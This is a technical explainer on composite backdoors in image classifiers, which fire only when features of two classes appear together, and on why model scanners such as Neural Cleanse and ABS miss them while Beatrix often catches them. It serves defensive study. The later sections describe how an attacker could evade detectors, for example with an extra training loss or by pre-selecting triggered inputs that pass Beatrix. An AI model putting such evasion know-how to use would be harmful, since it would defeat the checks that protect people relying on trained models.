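A composite trigger can also appear by chance. Two colleagues may stand in front of the same camera, or a pedestrian with an open umbrella may walk past a car. The backdoor then causes an error the attacker did not plan, and a user who notices it may investigate.

Photographs with a natural trigger made up, on average, 0.7% of the COCO training data, 1.1% of VOC and 0.2% of ILSVRC. At the COCO rate, if a system processed 1,000 similar photographs a day, about seven would contain the trigger. In face recognition, an attacker can make the trigger rarer by choosing two people who are unlikely to meet, but then has to bring them, or pictures of them, together to use the backdoor.

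Lin and colleagues did not measure how often natural triggers activate a backdoor by accident, or report a false trigger rate for incomplete triggers. They show one photograph in which the detector works normally when people appear with an umbrella that nobody is holding overhead. While developing a defence, they mixed images from random pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The backdoored network labelled mixtures containing an airplane as airplane most often and as bird next most often. Some of those mixtures also contained an automobile, which completes the trigger, so we can't tell from the ranking whether an airplane and a horse would also activate the backdoor.

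A backdoor trained on a combination of features can still activate when only part of that combination is present. *A4O* (2025) describes a backdoor meant to respond only when several artificial changes, such as slight warping and faint noise, appear together. The ASR was close to 100% with all of them present, but still around 20% to 40% with only one. Those triggers are not ordinary features, so the figures do not carry over directly to composite backdoors. In the 2017 face experiment, the researchers tried a wrong pattern, and it never activated the backdoor. The equivalent check for a composite trigger would use many pictures of A with people other than B.

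### Few independent tests

As of 2026, no independent group appears to have published its own success rates for the 2020 composite attack. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* comes closest, with a CIFAR-10 experiment that used the original code, but it gives only detection results for that experiment and no attack success rate. The 14 attacks in *UNIT* do not include the composite attack.

In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) call the composite attack well known but note that semantic backdoors, which respond to the content of an input, have been studied less than backdoors triggered by fixed patterns. In their experiments, they plant a different kind of semantic backdoor, in which the attacker adds unrelated images to one of the classes.

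*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) provides newer evidence that familiar features can be highly effective triggers. Its triggers are concepts that CLIP, a model trained on images and text, already represents, such as "engine" or "headlight". In its CIFAR-10 tests, the attack success rate was between 95.7% and 100%, with clean accuracy of about 96% to 98%. Each trigger is a single concept, however, so the experiments do not test whether a network can learn to respond only when two concepts appear together.

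## Why model scanners miss a composite trigger

Lin and colleagues tried two scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS. Both use trigger inversion, which means they try to reconstruct a trigger from the model itself. Neural Cleanse starts from the network's outputs, and ABS starts from single neurons inside it. With a patch trigger, either search tends to find the patch or something that works like it, because the patch is the easiest way to reach the target label, but a composite trigger offers no such easy way.

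### Neural Cleanse: an unusually small mask

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, treats a backdoor as a shortcut between classes. In a clean network, a change that makes the network classify pictures of every other class as class t has to outweigh what those pictures show, so it has to be fairly large. In a network with a patch backdoor, a change no larger than the patch is enough to reach the target class. The target class should therefore need a much smaller change than any other class.

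The scanner doesn't know which class is the target, so it runs the same search for each class in turn. It uses the stamping formula for patch triggers, x' = x(1 − m) + pm, but now the mask m and the pattern p are the unknowns:

choose m and p to minimise Σ L(f(x'), t) + λ|m|

The sum runs over clean pictures that the defender supplies. It falls as the network assigns more of the stamped pictures to t. The term |m| adds up the mask's values over all pixels, so it is roughly the number of pixels the patch covers, and λ sets how much that size counts. Mask values can be anything from 0 to 1, which lets the search adjust them in small steps. The scanner adjusts λ during the search so that the finished patch makes the network assign more than 99% of the pictures to t.

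This gives one mask per class, and the scanner then checks whether any of them is unusually small. For each mask it computes an anomaly index:

index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. A class counts as infected if its mask is smaller than the median and its index exceeds 2.

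In an invented example with ten classes, nine of the masks cover 58, 59, 60 and so on up to 66 pixels. If the tenth covers 12 pixels, the median is 61.5 and the MAD is 2.5. The tenth mask then has an index of 49.5 / (1.4826 × 2.5), or about 13.4, and the scanner reports a backdoor. If the tenth mask covers 57 pixels instead, the median and the MAD stay the same, but its index falls to about 1.2 and the scanner reports nothing. The tenth mask would have to cover fewer than about 54 pixels to be reported. Every class here has a patch that works, and the scanner reports a backdoor only if one patch is much smaller than the rest.

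The method worked well on patch backdoors, which it was designed to find. All six backdoored networks that Wang and colleagues scanned had an index above 3, while the matching clean networks were all below 2. On handwritten digits, where the real trigger was a square of 16 pixels, the search recovered a mask of size 12 in the same place.

Neural Cleanse has trouble with large patches. On traffic signs of 32 × 32 pixels, its index fell below the threshold once the square grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the picture. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) found that even with the full training set, and with patches covering only about 6% of a CIFAR-10 picture, Neural Cleanse detected just 60% to 73% of the backdoors, depending on the network. One network classified any picture with a yellow rectangle as an airplane, but about 40% of the searches for that class's trigger ended at a pattern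 that looked like a wing instead of the rectangle.

The wing is a natural trigger, which is a strong feature of one class that makes the network predict that class when someone stamps the feature on other pictures. Clean networks have natural triggers too. Neural Cleanse depends on the planted trigger being much smaller than the natural ones, and on its search finding the planted trigger.

### ABS: one neuron at a time

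ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) guides its search using the network's internals. It needs as few as one clean picture per class and works in two stages.

In the first stage, ABS runs a picture through the network and records how strongly each neuron responds. It then varies one neuron's value, holding the others in its layer fixed, and records how the class scores change. A neuron is suspicious if some value makes one class overtake the others for every picture. ABS ranks the neurons by the smallest increase each one causes across all the pictures, comparing the class it raises most with the runner-up. This filters out neurons that matter only for some pictures and neurons that represent a feature shared by several classes.

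Some benign neurons pass this stage because they also raise one class strongly, as a neuron for deer antlers does. In the second stage, ABS therefore tries to find a small change to the input for each of the top ten candidates that activates the neuron strongly and leaves the others in its layer as they were. This is usually impossible for a benign neuron, because the pixels that activate it also activate many others. A neuron that responds to a foreign patch is easier to activate separately.

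ABS then stamps the constructed trigger on clean pictures and measures the share whose classification changes to the suspected label. This share is the attack success rate of the reverse-engineered trigger (REASR), and a high value suggests a backdoor. ABS searches separately for patches and for filters that change the whole picture, like those in a photo app, and computes a REASR for each.

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored networks and 144 clean ones. The REASR was at or near 100% for most of the backdoored networks and never below 77%. Most of the clean networks scored much lower, although a few trained on CIFAR-10 reached 80% because of natural triggers such as antlers.

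ABS assumes that one trigger works on any picture and that stimulating one neuron is enough to reveal it. The ABS paper excludes attacks that need combinations of several triggers, so a composite backdoor was outside its stated scope before anyone had published one. ABS failing to detect one therefore confirms a known limit. Two of the people who built ABS also worked on the composite attack and would have known about it.

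### The scans of 2020

Lin and colleagues ran both scanners on clean networks and on networks with a composite backdoor:

| Network | Measure | Clean | Composite backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse, anomaly index | 1.37 | 1.26 |
| Traffic signs | Neural Cleanse, anomaly index | 1.57 | 1.60 |
| Faces | Neural Cleanse, anomaly index | unfinished | unfinished |
| CIFAR-10 | ABS, REASR for patches | 0.24 | 0.22 |
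| CIFAR-10 | ABS, REASR for filters | 0 | 0 |

In the scans that finished, no backdoored network came close to being flagged. On CIFAR-10 the differences between the backdoored and clean networks were too small to be meaningful, though the backdoored one looked slightly less suspicious by both measures. ABS had 50 pictures, so a gap of 0.02 in REASR is about one picture. The anomaly indices are also what chance alone would produce, since the smallest of ten values drawn from a normal distribution lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean.

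The team tested Neural Cleanse under favourable conditions. They gave it the full validation set and, because its search starts from random values, ran it ten times and averaged the results.

Two further measurements help explain the failures. The team tracked the smallest mask Neural Cleanse had found as its search went on. In a network with a patch backdoor, the mask soon became exceptionally small. The masks for the clean and composite networks stayed similar in size throughout, and the same was true of ten other networks the team inspected. The team also measured how much the strongest neuron response in each layer rose when the trigger was present. The patch caused a large rise, but the composite trigger caused no obvious one.

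Both measurements are consistent with the explanation that a composite backdoor adds no new dominant feature. But the two kinds of attack being compared also differ in trigger size and success rate.

### What happens when part of the training data is missing

A cleaner comparison comes from networks that share the same trigger, target, architecture and number of poisoned samples. Lin and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 attack, with "bird" as the target label, left out one part of the training data at a time, and scanned each network with ABS:

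| Normal samples | Mixed samples | Poisoned samples | Clean accuracy | ASR | REASR, patch | REASR, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 82.7% | – | 0.24 | 0 |
| 25,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 82.4% | 80.8% | 0.22 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 81.2% | 98.4% | **1.0** | 0 |
| 0 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 78.7% | 79.9% | 0 | **1.0** |

The network trained without mixed samples had learned the seam left by the mixer's vertical cut instead of the combination of features, and ABS detected this backdoor. The trigger ABS reconstructed was a straight line that matched the cut, and it caused the network to classify every test picture as the target label.

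This is the best causal evidence in the paper. It shows that ABS worked on this kind of network and could find a backdoor planted with the same poisoned samples, provided the network had learned a single strong new feature from them. Adding mixed samples removed that feature, and the REASR fell from 1.0 to the level of a clean network.

The result without normal samples is harder to interpret. ABS found no patch, but it found a filter that made the network give every test picture the same label. Lin and colleagues believe that ABS picked up the seams as a filter. However, every training picture for this network had a seam, and only about 18% of them had the label "bird", so the seam by itself predicted little. The network's training also included no unmixed pictures, which may have left it with some other weakness that a filter can exploit.

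The scanner also missed the backdoor when only part of a clean network was retrained. As retraining went from the last layer to the last three and then the last five, the ASR rose from 22.5% to 77.0%, but the REASR for patches was 0.36, 0.24 and 0.28. The REASR was highest for the weakest backdoor, so it did not reflect the composite backdoor's strength.

The networks that ABS caught in the ablation had learned a different backdoor, with a seam as the trigger in at least one case. In the network that escaped, the trigger consists of familiar features and requires two of them at once. The ablation doesn't show which of these two differences matters more. Testing a backdoor that needs two foreign marks together would help to separate them, and so would testing one triggered by a single familiar object. The results are also limited to one network per setting and to ABS, since Lin and colleagues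 give no Neural Cleanse results for the ablated networks.

### The space between two classes

Lin and colleagues explain the difference geometrically. They treat every input as a point in a space with separate regions for classes A, B and C. Images that contain features of both A and B lie between the regions for A and B, and the attack reassigns that part of the space to C.

A patch backdoor changes the map much more than a composite one does. Liu and colleagues describe it as a sharp ridge that cuts across the whole space, because the model assigns a picture of any class to the target class once it carries the patch. A scanner can start from any picture and reach the ridge by moving in the right direction. A composite backdoor's pocket between A and B is much harder to reach from a picture of some other class, such as a horse.

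This explanation fits CIFAR-10 well, where the two halves of the trigger fill the whole picture, but it fits faces less well. The face backdoor also works in trigger-plus-other mode, with an ASR of 81.7%, so a patch showing two faces works on most pictures. Neural Cleanse could still miss this patch for two reasons. The patch has to be large enough to show both people, so it may be no smaller than the natural triggers of other classes. It also falls short of the 99% success rate that Neural Cleanse requires, although an optimised patch might do better than one made from ordinary photographs.

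### A toy model of the search

A small invented model, with made-up numbers, shows how a search can miss the combination. As in the earlier sketch of the rule, a and b measure the evidence for A and B from 0 to 1. The picture already shows some other object, whose class has a score of 5. The remaining scores are

- A = 4a
- B = 4b
- C = 10 × max(0, a + b − 1)

| Features added to the picture | a | b | Score A | Score B | Score C | Other object | Output |
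|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | other object |
| All of A | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | other object |
| All of B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 | other object |
| Half of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | other object |
| All of both | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 5 | C |

The search in Neural Cleanse makes small changes and keeps those that bring the network closer to outputting C. At the start, adding a little of A or B alone leaves C's score at zero, and so does adding all of A. The penalty on mask size also removes pixels that don't help, so it would erase half of the trigger before the other half could appear. In a patch backdoor with the score 10p, where p is the evidence for the patch, adding even a little of the patch raises the score, so the search can make progress from the first step.

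A real network also recognises C by C's own features. If c measures the evidence for these features and adds 8c to C's score, the search can raise that score gradually by adding them. It does so until c passes 0.625 and C overtakes the other object. The search would do the same in a clean network, so its mask is the same size and the anomaly index stays normal. The 2020 scans showed this pattern.

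The toy model also suggests that the search might get a signal from the defender's clean pictures that show A. In these pictures a is already 1, so the score of C is 10b and rises as soon as the search adds a little of B. Only one picture in ten shows A in CIFAR-10, so the slope from adding B, averaged over all pictures, is about 1, compared with 8 for C's own features. With 1,283 people instead of ten classes, the average slope would be close to zero.

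Running the search on pictures of A alone would remove this dilution. Wang and colleagues propose a variant for partial backdoors that searches each pair of source and target classes separately, and it found one in a network for handwritten digits. Lin and colleagues report no scan of this kind. Such a scan might find that adding parts of an automobile makes the network classify airplanes as birds unusually easily, but it is unclear whether that mask would stand out among the masks for ordinary pairs. The method also takes a lot of computation, with 90 pairs to search for ten classes and about 1.6 million for 1,283, although Wang and colleagues suggest a divide-and-conquer search to reduce it.

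The flat stretch in the toy model comes from the max function, but a network could follow the same rule without that function. With C = 10(a + b) − 12, C scores −2 with either feature alone and 8 with both, so the outputs in the table stay the same. C's score now rises from the first step, however, and a search could follow that rise. Neural Cleanse might still report nothing, because a patch with the features of two objects is unlikely to be smaller than one with the features of C alone. The published measurements are consistent with the search never finding the combination, and also with it passing over the combination because the mask would be too large.

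It is similarly unclear which stage of ABS failed, because Lin and colleagues don't report it. If one neuron computes max(0, a + b − 1), stimulating it would raise C for every picture, so the first stage would list it as a suspect. The second stage would then have to build a small patch that activates the neuron, and its search would run into the same flat stretch. If the network instead spreads the rule over many neurons, the first stage would miss it.

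An experiment in the ABS paper makes it a little more likely that the second stage is where the scan fails. Liu and colleagues trained patch backdoors with extra loss terms to keep any single neuron from standing out. ABS still detected all of them once it examined 40 suspect neurons instead of ten, so spreading a backdoor over more neurons was not enough to hide a patch.

### AND, not XOR

The name "XOR-like", which Lin and colleagues give to the implanted condition, does not describe when the backdoor activates. XOR is true when exactly one of two things is present, and AND is true only when both are:

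| A present | B present | XOR | AND | Network should output C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | no | no |
| yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

The backdoor follows AND in every row, while XOR only describes when the network should answer A or B. This may be the intended meaning, because the paper's drawing shows A and B on either side with C in between.

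A backdoor that really followed XOR would activate on A alone, so a scanner could find it by adding one familiar feature. With AND, neither feature alone activates the backdoor.

The logic of the rule also affects how difficult it is to implant. A network can compute AND with one weighted sum and one threshold, but XOR needs an additional layer. If the earlier layers of a clean network already gave reliable values for a and b, the final layer alone could produce C = 10(a + b) − 12. So the low ASR after retraining only that layer on CIFAR-10 is more likely due to poor evidence for the two objects than to the logic of the rule.

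### How far the tests go

The claim that neither scanner found any of the backdoors is based on scans of a small part of the seven tasks. ABS ran only on CIFAR-10 because the version available at the time was built for that dataset. Neural Cleanse finished its scans on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. It was designed for image classifiers, and the team did not try it on news topics or object detection.

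Neural Cleanse had to search the face network's 1,283 classes one by one, and the team stopped it after four days. The scan was too slow to finish, which leaves open whether it would have found the backdoor. Wang and colleagues scanned a smaller network with the same number of classes and smaller pictures in 5.2 hours, at about 15 seconds per class. For larger face networks with 2,622 classes, they estimate up to 17 days. At that rate, 1,283 classes would take a little over eight days, so the scan may have been about halfway through.

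The ranking of the classes settles early in the search, so Wang and colleagues also tried running a few steps for every class, then finishing the search only for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones. This cut the search from 5.2 hours to 1.3 and still found the patch backdoor. Lin and colleagues do not mention trying this shortcut.

Even a finished scan might have been hard to interpret. If mask sizes follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of classes, or 29 out of 1,283, would fall far enough below the median to be flagged by chance. In Wang and colleagues' own face network, the scanner flagged the real target and 23 clean classes. A composite target could appear in such a list without standing out.

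The results also apply only to these two ways of searching for a trigger. Scanners that look for other traces could do better.

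## Detectors that check each input while the model runs

Lin and colleagues tested composite backdoors only against model scanners. They mentioned STRIP, a well-known input-level detector, as related work but did not run it, so the claim that composite triggers also evade input-level detectors needs separate evidence.

Input-level detectors look for different signs than scanners do. STRIP and SentiNet check whether part of the input controls the network's answer regardless of what surrounds it. Beatrix checks whether the network's internal activity is normal for the label it gave. A composite trigger may well evade STRIP and SentiNet, but Beatrix is more likely to detect it.

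### STRIP: blending the input with other pictures

A patch trigger is useful to an attacker because it works on any picture. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this property to detect the attack. If the patch overrides everything else in a picture, it should also override a second picture blended with the first. The detector makes many copies of the incoming input, blends each with a different clean picture kept by the defender, and runs the blends through the network. It needs only the network's outputs, so it works even when the defender cannot see inside the model.

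The STRIP team illustrate this with handwritten digits. They stamped a small square on 600 training images and labelled them all 7. The resulting network classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly and 99.86% of digits with the square as 7. When they blended a clean 8 separately with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the network's predictions varied. When they added the square to the same 8 and repeated the blending, the prediction was 7 every time.

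STRIP measures this consistency with entropy, which is low when a network puts nearly all its confidence in one class and high when it spreads it out:

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Here p_k is the share the network gives to class k. An output of (0.98, 0.02) has an entropy of 0.14 bits, and an output of (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) has 1.92 bits. STRIP calculates the entropy for each blend, averages the results and flags the input if the average is below a threshold. The defender sets the threshold using clean pictures, for example so that 1% of them fall below it. Gao and colleagues report that STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered inputs overall at that setting. Patch size made little difference, which is an advantage over scanners that look for small triggers.

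Average entropy doesn't measure whether the network's answers change from one blend to the next. If the network answered "5" with 99% confidence for one blend and "3" with 99% confidence for the next, the average would still be low. STRIP therefore depends on clean blends making the network unsure, as well as changing its answer.

### What blending may do to a composite trigger

Blending may weaken A and B so much that the network no longer recognises the combination. This is an inference from how the attack and the detector work, not a measured result.

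The toy model used earlier for the scanners shows how this works. With a and b as the evidence for A and B, the scores are 4a for A, 4b for B, 10 × max(0, a + b − 1) for C and 5 for any other fully visible object. In an unblended picture of A and B, C's share is more than 99%. Suppose blending with a picture of another object, D, reduces the evidence for everything in both pictures to 0.7. C's score drops from 10 to 4, because both halves of the trigger are weaker but the threshold is the same. The score of a patch backdoor, 10p, where p is the evidence for the patch, drops only to 7.

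With five classes (A, B, C, D and another object, E), the blends give these results:

| Input blended with a picture of D | Share of C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of A and B (composite trigger) | 45% | 1.87 bits |
| Picture of E with a patch trigger | 94% | 0.39 bits |
| Clean picture of E | 1% | 1.28 bits |

A threshold somewhat below 1.28 bits would catch the patch but miss the composite trigger. In this example the composite even looks less suspicious than the clean picture, because the network has four plausible answers.

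The result depends on how strongly blending affects the features. If a and b fell only to 0.9, C would keep more than 95% of the share and STRIP would flag the input. The face backdoor might also survive blending, because it usually still works when a third person is in the picture. However, those pictures left the faces of A and B intact, whereas blending degrades them. The CIFAR-10 backdoor is probably more fragile, since its poisoned samples show only half of each object. STRIP might therefore catch composite triggers on one task and miss them on another.

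### Saliency detectors

*SentiNet* (2018) describes a detector for attacks that are "localized" and "universal", meaning that they occupy a small connected part of the picture and work on any picture. The detector uses a saliency method to find the regions that contributed most to the network's answer. It then cuts out the most important connected region and pastes it onto clean pictures. If this changes the labels of most of them, the detector treats the region as a trigger.

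When two faces are on opposite sides of a photograph, no small region contains both. If the detector cuts out only A's face and pastes it onto other pictures, that face alone should not make the network answer C. If the two faces are close together, the detector might cut out both and find that pasting them makes the network label most pictures C. In CIFAR-10, the two objects fill the whole picture, so a pasted region of that size would cover the clean picture completely. An ordinary airplane pasted the same way would also pass the test for a trigger.

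According to *SentiNet*, even an attacker who knows how the detector works can evade it only by making the trigger region so inconspicuous that the trigger no longer works on random pictures. That argument covers attacks that use a single region, but not attacks that split the trigger between two regions, each conspicuous but harmless on its own.

### Beatrix: features that do not match the label

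*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* presents a detector that compares the network's internal activity for an input with its activity for clean pictures of the predicted class. The detector does not alter the input, but it requires access to the model's internals.

A convolutional layer contains many channels, each of which responds to one kind of visual pattern and gives a value for every position in the picture. Let v be a table with one row per channel and one column per position. Beatrix calculates its Gram matrix:

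G = v vᵀ, or G_ij = Σ v_ik v_jk over all positions k

The entry G_ii measures how strongly channel i responds across the picture, and G_ij is large when channels i and j respond strongly in the same places. Beatrix also calculates higher-order versions, which give more weight to the strongest responses. It raises the values in v to a power p, multiplies them, and takes the p-th root of the result. Most of the experiments use orders 1 to 4. A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 different entries per order, so the detector has a very detailed description of each input.

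The defender supplies about 30 clean pictures per class. For each class and each entry, Beatrix finds the median and the MAD, the measure of spread that Neural Cleanse also uses, and sets a normal range of the median plus or minus 10 times the MAD. An entry s of a new input then contributes

- 0 if it lies within the range,
- (min − s) / min if it lies below the range, and
- (s − max) / max if it lies above.

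The input's deviation is the average over all entries. Beatrix flags the input if its deviation exceeds a threshold, which the defender can set so that 95% of clean pictures stay below it.

An example shows why a composite stands out. Suppose three channels, for wheels, wings and beaks, give six different entries at the first order. For clean birds, the entry for wheels has a median of 2 and a MAD of 0.1, so its normal range is 1 to 3. The entry for wings and beaks together has a median of 20 and a MAD of 1, so its range is 10 to 30. The network labels a picture of an airplane and an automobile "bird". The entry for wheels is 9, which contributes (9 − 3) / 3 = 2, and the entry for wings and beaks is 4, which contributes (10 − 4) / 10 = 0.6. If the other four entries are normal, the deviation is 2.6 / 6, or about 0.43, while most real birds have a deviation at or near zero.

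The composite attack evades scanners by using features the network has already learned. When an image containing an airplane and an automobile is classified as a bird, Beatrix compares the image's features with those the network normally computes for birds, so it can detect the mismatch even without a new dominant feature.

The attack's training procedure makes this comparison harder because the contrastive term in the loss pulls the embeddings of composites towards those of real pictures of C. If this worked perfectly in the layer that Beatrix examines, there would be nothing left to detect. Gram matrices have an advantage over methods that compare only average activations, because they could reveal differences in how the channels vary together even if composites and real pictures had the same average.

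### Two direct tests

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* tests Beatrix on the CIFAR-10 composite backdoor. At a false positive rate of 5%, Beatrix caught 92.11% of the triggered inputs. The area under the curve (AUC) was 96.88%, meaning a randomly chosen triggered input had a higher deviation than a randomly chosen clean one about 97% of the time. Composite triggers were not unusually hard to detect compared with the other attacks in the paper. At the same false positive rate, Beatrix caught 99.99% of triggered inputs when the trigger was a reflection and 89.90% when it was slight image warping.

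Beatrix can also collect inputs over time and test whether those with the same label form two distinct groups. In the composite network, "bird" was the only class whose score exceeded the threshold. A defender could therefore identify the attacker's target label as well as suspicious inputs.

Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, report a second test, on handwritten digits. They trained a network to read half a 0 joined to half a 1 as a 2. The ASR was 95.4%, so at least one success rate for the composite attack comes from outside the original team. Beatrix caught 87.3% of the triggered inputs at a 5% false positive rate, and its test on collected inputs again identified the target class.

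The digit result is the weaker of the two. The network's clean accuracy was 86.1%, compared with 99.1% for another backdoored network the team trained on the same data, so this was a poor version of the attack. The paper also gives 87.3% as the share of inputs that Beatrix missed in a different digit experiment. The repeated figure may be a coincidence or a misplaced number.

The CIFAR-10 test covers only one combination of classes, and the paper does not report the number of composite inputs or whether the 92.11% includes composites that failed to activate the backdoor. The two papers also share an author, so they are not fully independent. Still, two detections on two datasets are enough to reject the general claim that composite triggers evade input-level detectors.

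These results may not hold for other detectors. SCAn is the most similar to Beatrix, since it also examines internal representations. It treats each representation as a class identity plus a variation that all classes share, such as a smile, and looks for classes that seem to contain two identities. Composites labelled "bird" could form a second identity, so SCAn might find them. When it checks inputs one at a time, however, it needs roughly 50 triggered images before it becomes reliable, and an attacker may need only one. How well SCAn detects composite triggers is an open question. The same is true of SCALE-UP, which, like STRIP, looks for unusually stable predictions, and of the newer detectors TED and IBD-PSC.

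Beatrix also needs enough clean data. With 30 pictures for each of the 1,283 people in the face network of Lin and colleagues, the defender would need 38,490 verified photographs. The detector can work with as few as eight pictures per class, but that would still require 10,264. Once the defender has prepared the class statistics, Beatrix is fast, taking about 35 microseconds per input in a test on traffic signs, compared with 0.04 seconds for STRIP and 13.58 seconds for SCAn.

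### A hundred triggered inputs in a million

A detection rate of 92% sounds high, but its practical value depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a system processes a million inputs, of which 100 contain the trigger. At the rates measured on CIFAR-10, Beatrix would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered inputs | 92 | 8 | 100 |
| Clean inputs | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |
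| Total | 50,087 | 949,913 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one alarm in 544 would be genuine. The defender could not detect the attack by counting alarms either, because the attack adds only 92, and the number of false alarms would vary by around 200 between batches of one million inputs through chance alone.

Published detection scores don't reflect this problem because researchers usually test on balanced data. In the main comparison in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, half of the test inputs contain a trigger, and more than 95% of the alarms are genuine. The same detector would produce mostly false alarms in a system where inputs with triggers are rare.

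A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the paper gives no detection rate for composites at false positive rates below 5%. Even at a rate of 0.1%, the million inputs would produce about 1,000 false alarms. If Beatrix still caught all 100 attacks, which is unlikely at a stricter setting, about one alarm in 11 would be a real attack.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. A door camera can ask a person to step forward for another photograph, which may be tolerable for one visitor in 20. An investigator could not examine 50,000 pictures by hand to find 92 attacks. The test on collected inputs may be more useful there, since a defender who learns that a model is backdoored can stop using it without identifying every attack. But that test needs enough triggered inputs to form a visible group. In a balanced ten-class system, 100 triggered inputs would be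 only 0.1% of the roughly 100,000 inputs labelled "bird".

### Evidence from related backdoors

Experiments on other unusual triggers suggest how well STRIP and SentiNet might detect composite triggers, but only by analogy, because none of those triggers combines features from two known classes.

One comparison comes from dynamic backdoors, in which every picture needs its own trigger pattern and the pattern made for one picture does not work on another. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* compares four input-level detectors on CIFAR-10 using the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine:

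| Detector | F1, fixed patches | F1, dynamic triggers |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 91.7% | 28.3% |
| SentiNet | 93.5% | 0% |
| SCAn | 93.5% | 33.0% |
| Beatrix | 97.2% | 97.2% |

STRIP and SentiNet both move the trigger into a new context and rely on it still working there. Dynamic triggers are designed to fail in a new context. A composite trigger might also fail if it loses one of its two halves, but it can survive, as the face experiments with a third person show. STRIP and SentiNet would therefore probably do no worse against composite triggers than they do in this table.

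A horizontal-class backdoor is closer in logic to a composite backdoor. It responds to a foreign mark only when the picture also has an ordinary feature irrelevant to the classification. For example, a face recognition network misidentifies anyone who wears sunglasses and smiles, but not someone who does only one. The "partial" backdoors described earlier also depend on two conditions, but their second condition is the picture's class. Ma and colleagues train the horizontal version on poisoned samples that have both the mark and the feature, and on "cover" samples that have only the mark and keep their true labels.

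In one traffic sign network, the mark was a white square and the feature was rain. The attack success rate was 99.2%, while incomplete triggers activated the backdoor at most 1.3% of the time. A network can evidently learn to require both conditions, at least when one is a foreign mark and the training data include examples with only part of the trigger. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, STRIP missed every triggered traffic sign and 76% to 79% of triggered faces. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the mark no longer dominating the prediction. The same reasoning applies to composite triggers, and this is the best available support for the idea that STRIP would often miss them.

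A detector that catches the 2020 composite attack may miss another attack that also combines conditions. In the horizontal-class tests where the attacker controlled training, Beatrix missed 87.3% of the triggered digits, 71.4% of the traffic signs and 93.8% of the faces. The face result may understate how well Beatrix works, because the team had only five clean pictures per person. Ma and colleagues say Beatrix failed because it relies on class statistics and this backdoor does not depend on class. That explanation is incomplete, since a triggered picture still receives the target label and Beatrix still compares it with clean pictures of that class. Perhaps the training made triggered pictures resemble the target class more closely inside the network.

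In *BELT*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023) make ordinary patch backdoors more selective in a similar way. They cover 20% of the trigger in some training pictures and label those pictures correctly, which teaches the network to ignore damaged triggers. Qiu and colleagues point out that many defences, including those that overlay pictures, depend on imperfect copies of the trigger still activating the backdoor. Composite training may have a comparable effect without any extra samples, because every ordinary picture of A or B contains half of the trigger and keeps its true label.

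An attacker can also train a backdoor to evade Beatrix. Its developers tested this by training dynamic backdoors on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that makes the Gram matrices of triggered pictures resemble those of the target class. At a moderate weight, clean accuracy was 89.8%, about four points below that of the ordinary dynamic backdoor, and the ASR was 94.6%. Beatrix then caught 83.3% of triggered inputs at a false positive rate of 5%, but only 51.7% at 1%. Doubling the weight reduced detection at the 1% rate to 14.0%, but it also reduced clean accuracy to 69.5%, which a customer would notice. The composite attacker controls training and already uses a loss term that pulls composites towards C, so adding this one would be a small step, though its effect on a composite backdoor is unknown.

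Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, question whether a backdoor has to work most of the time. They implant an ordinary backdoor, then continue training on correctly labelled triggered pictures until the backdoor's success rate is low. STRIP, Neural Cleanse and two other defences lose much of their signal and classify the resulting models as clean. The attacker tries many triggered inputs on a private copy of the model, then uses one that works. The experiments cover patches, blended patterns, warping and learned perturbations, but not composites, which had high success rates in the 2020 tests.

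The private search could still help a composite attacker. Beatrix detects 92% of triggered inputs, so about eight in 100 get past it. Someone who trained the network and has some clean pictures could run Beatrix on many photographs of A and B in advance, then use only those that activate the backdoor with a low deviation. The attacker would have to guess the defender's threshold, but the 92% rate applies to triggered inputs that nobody has selected this way.

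## Defences that can find a composite backdoor

A defender can look for a composite trigger by giving the network images that combine two classes and checking whether it predicts a third. Lin and colleagues proposed such a test in their 2020 paper. It detected the composite backdoors in all the CIFAR-10 networks they tested, but the defender has to combine images the same way the attacker did, and the work grows quickly with the number of classes. Another method, Ex-RAY, reconstructs triggers as Neural Cleanse and ABS do, but evaluates them by their features instead of their size.

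### Mixing pairs of classes

The mixing test needs a small set of clean pictures and a mixer. The defender repeatedly mixes two random pictures and records the network's prediction. For each class, the defender then counts how often the network predicted each label when that class was in the mixture. Lin and colleagues call this count the global prediction frequency.

The network with the airplane-automobile backdoor output "bird" unusually often for mixtures containing an airplane and for mixtures containing an automobile. When two classes share an unusually frequent output like this, the test forms a candidate rule, in this case that airplane and automobile together lead to "bird". It scores the rule by how far the frequencies stand out, and counts the network as backdoored if the score is high enough.

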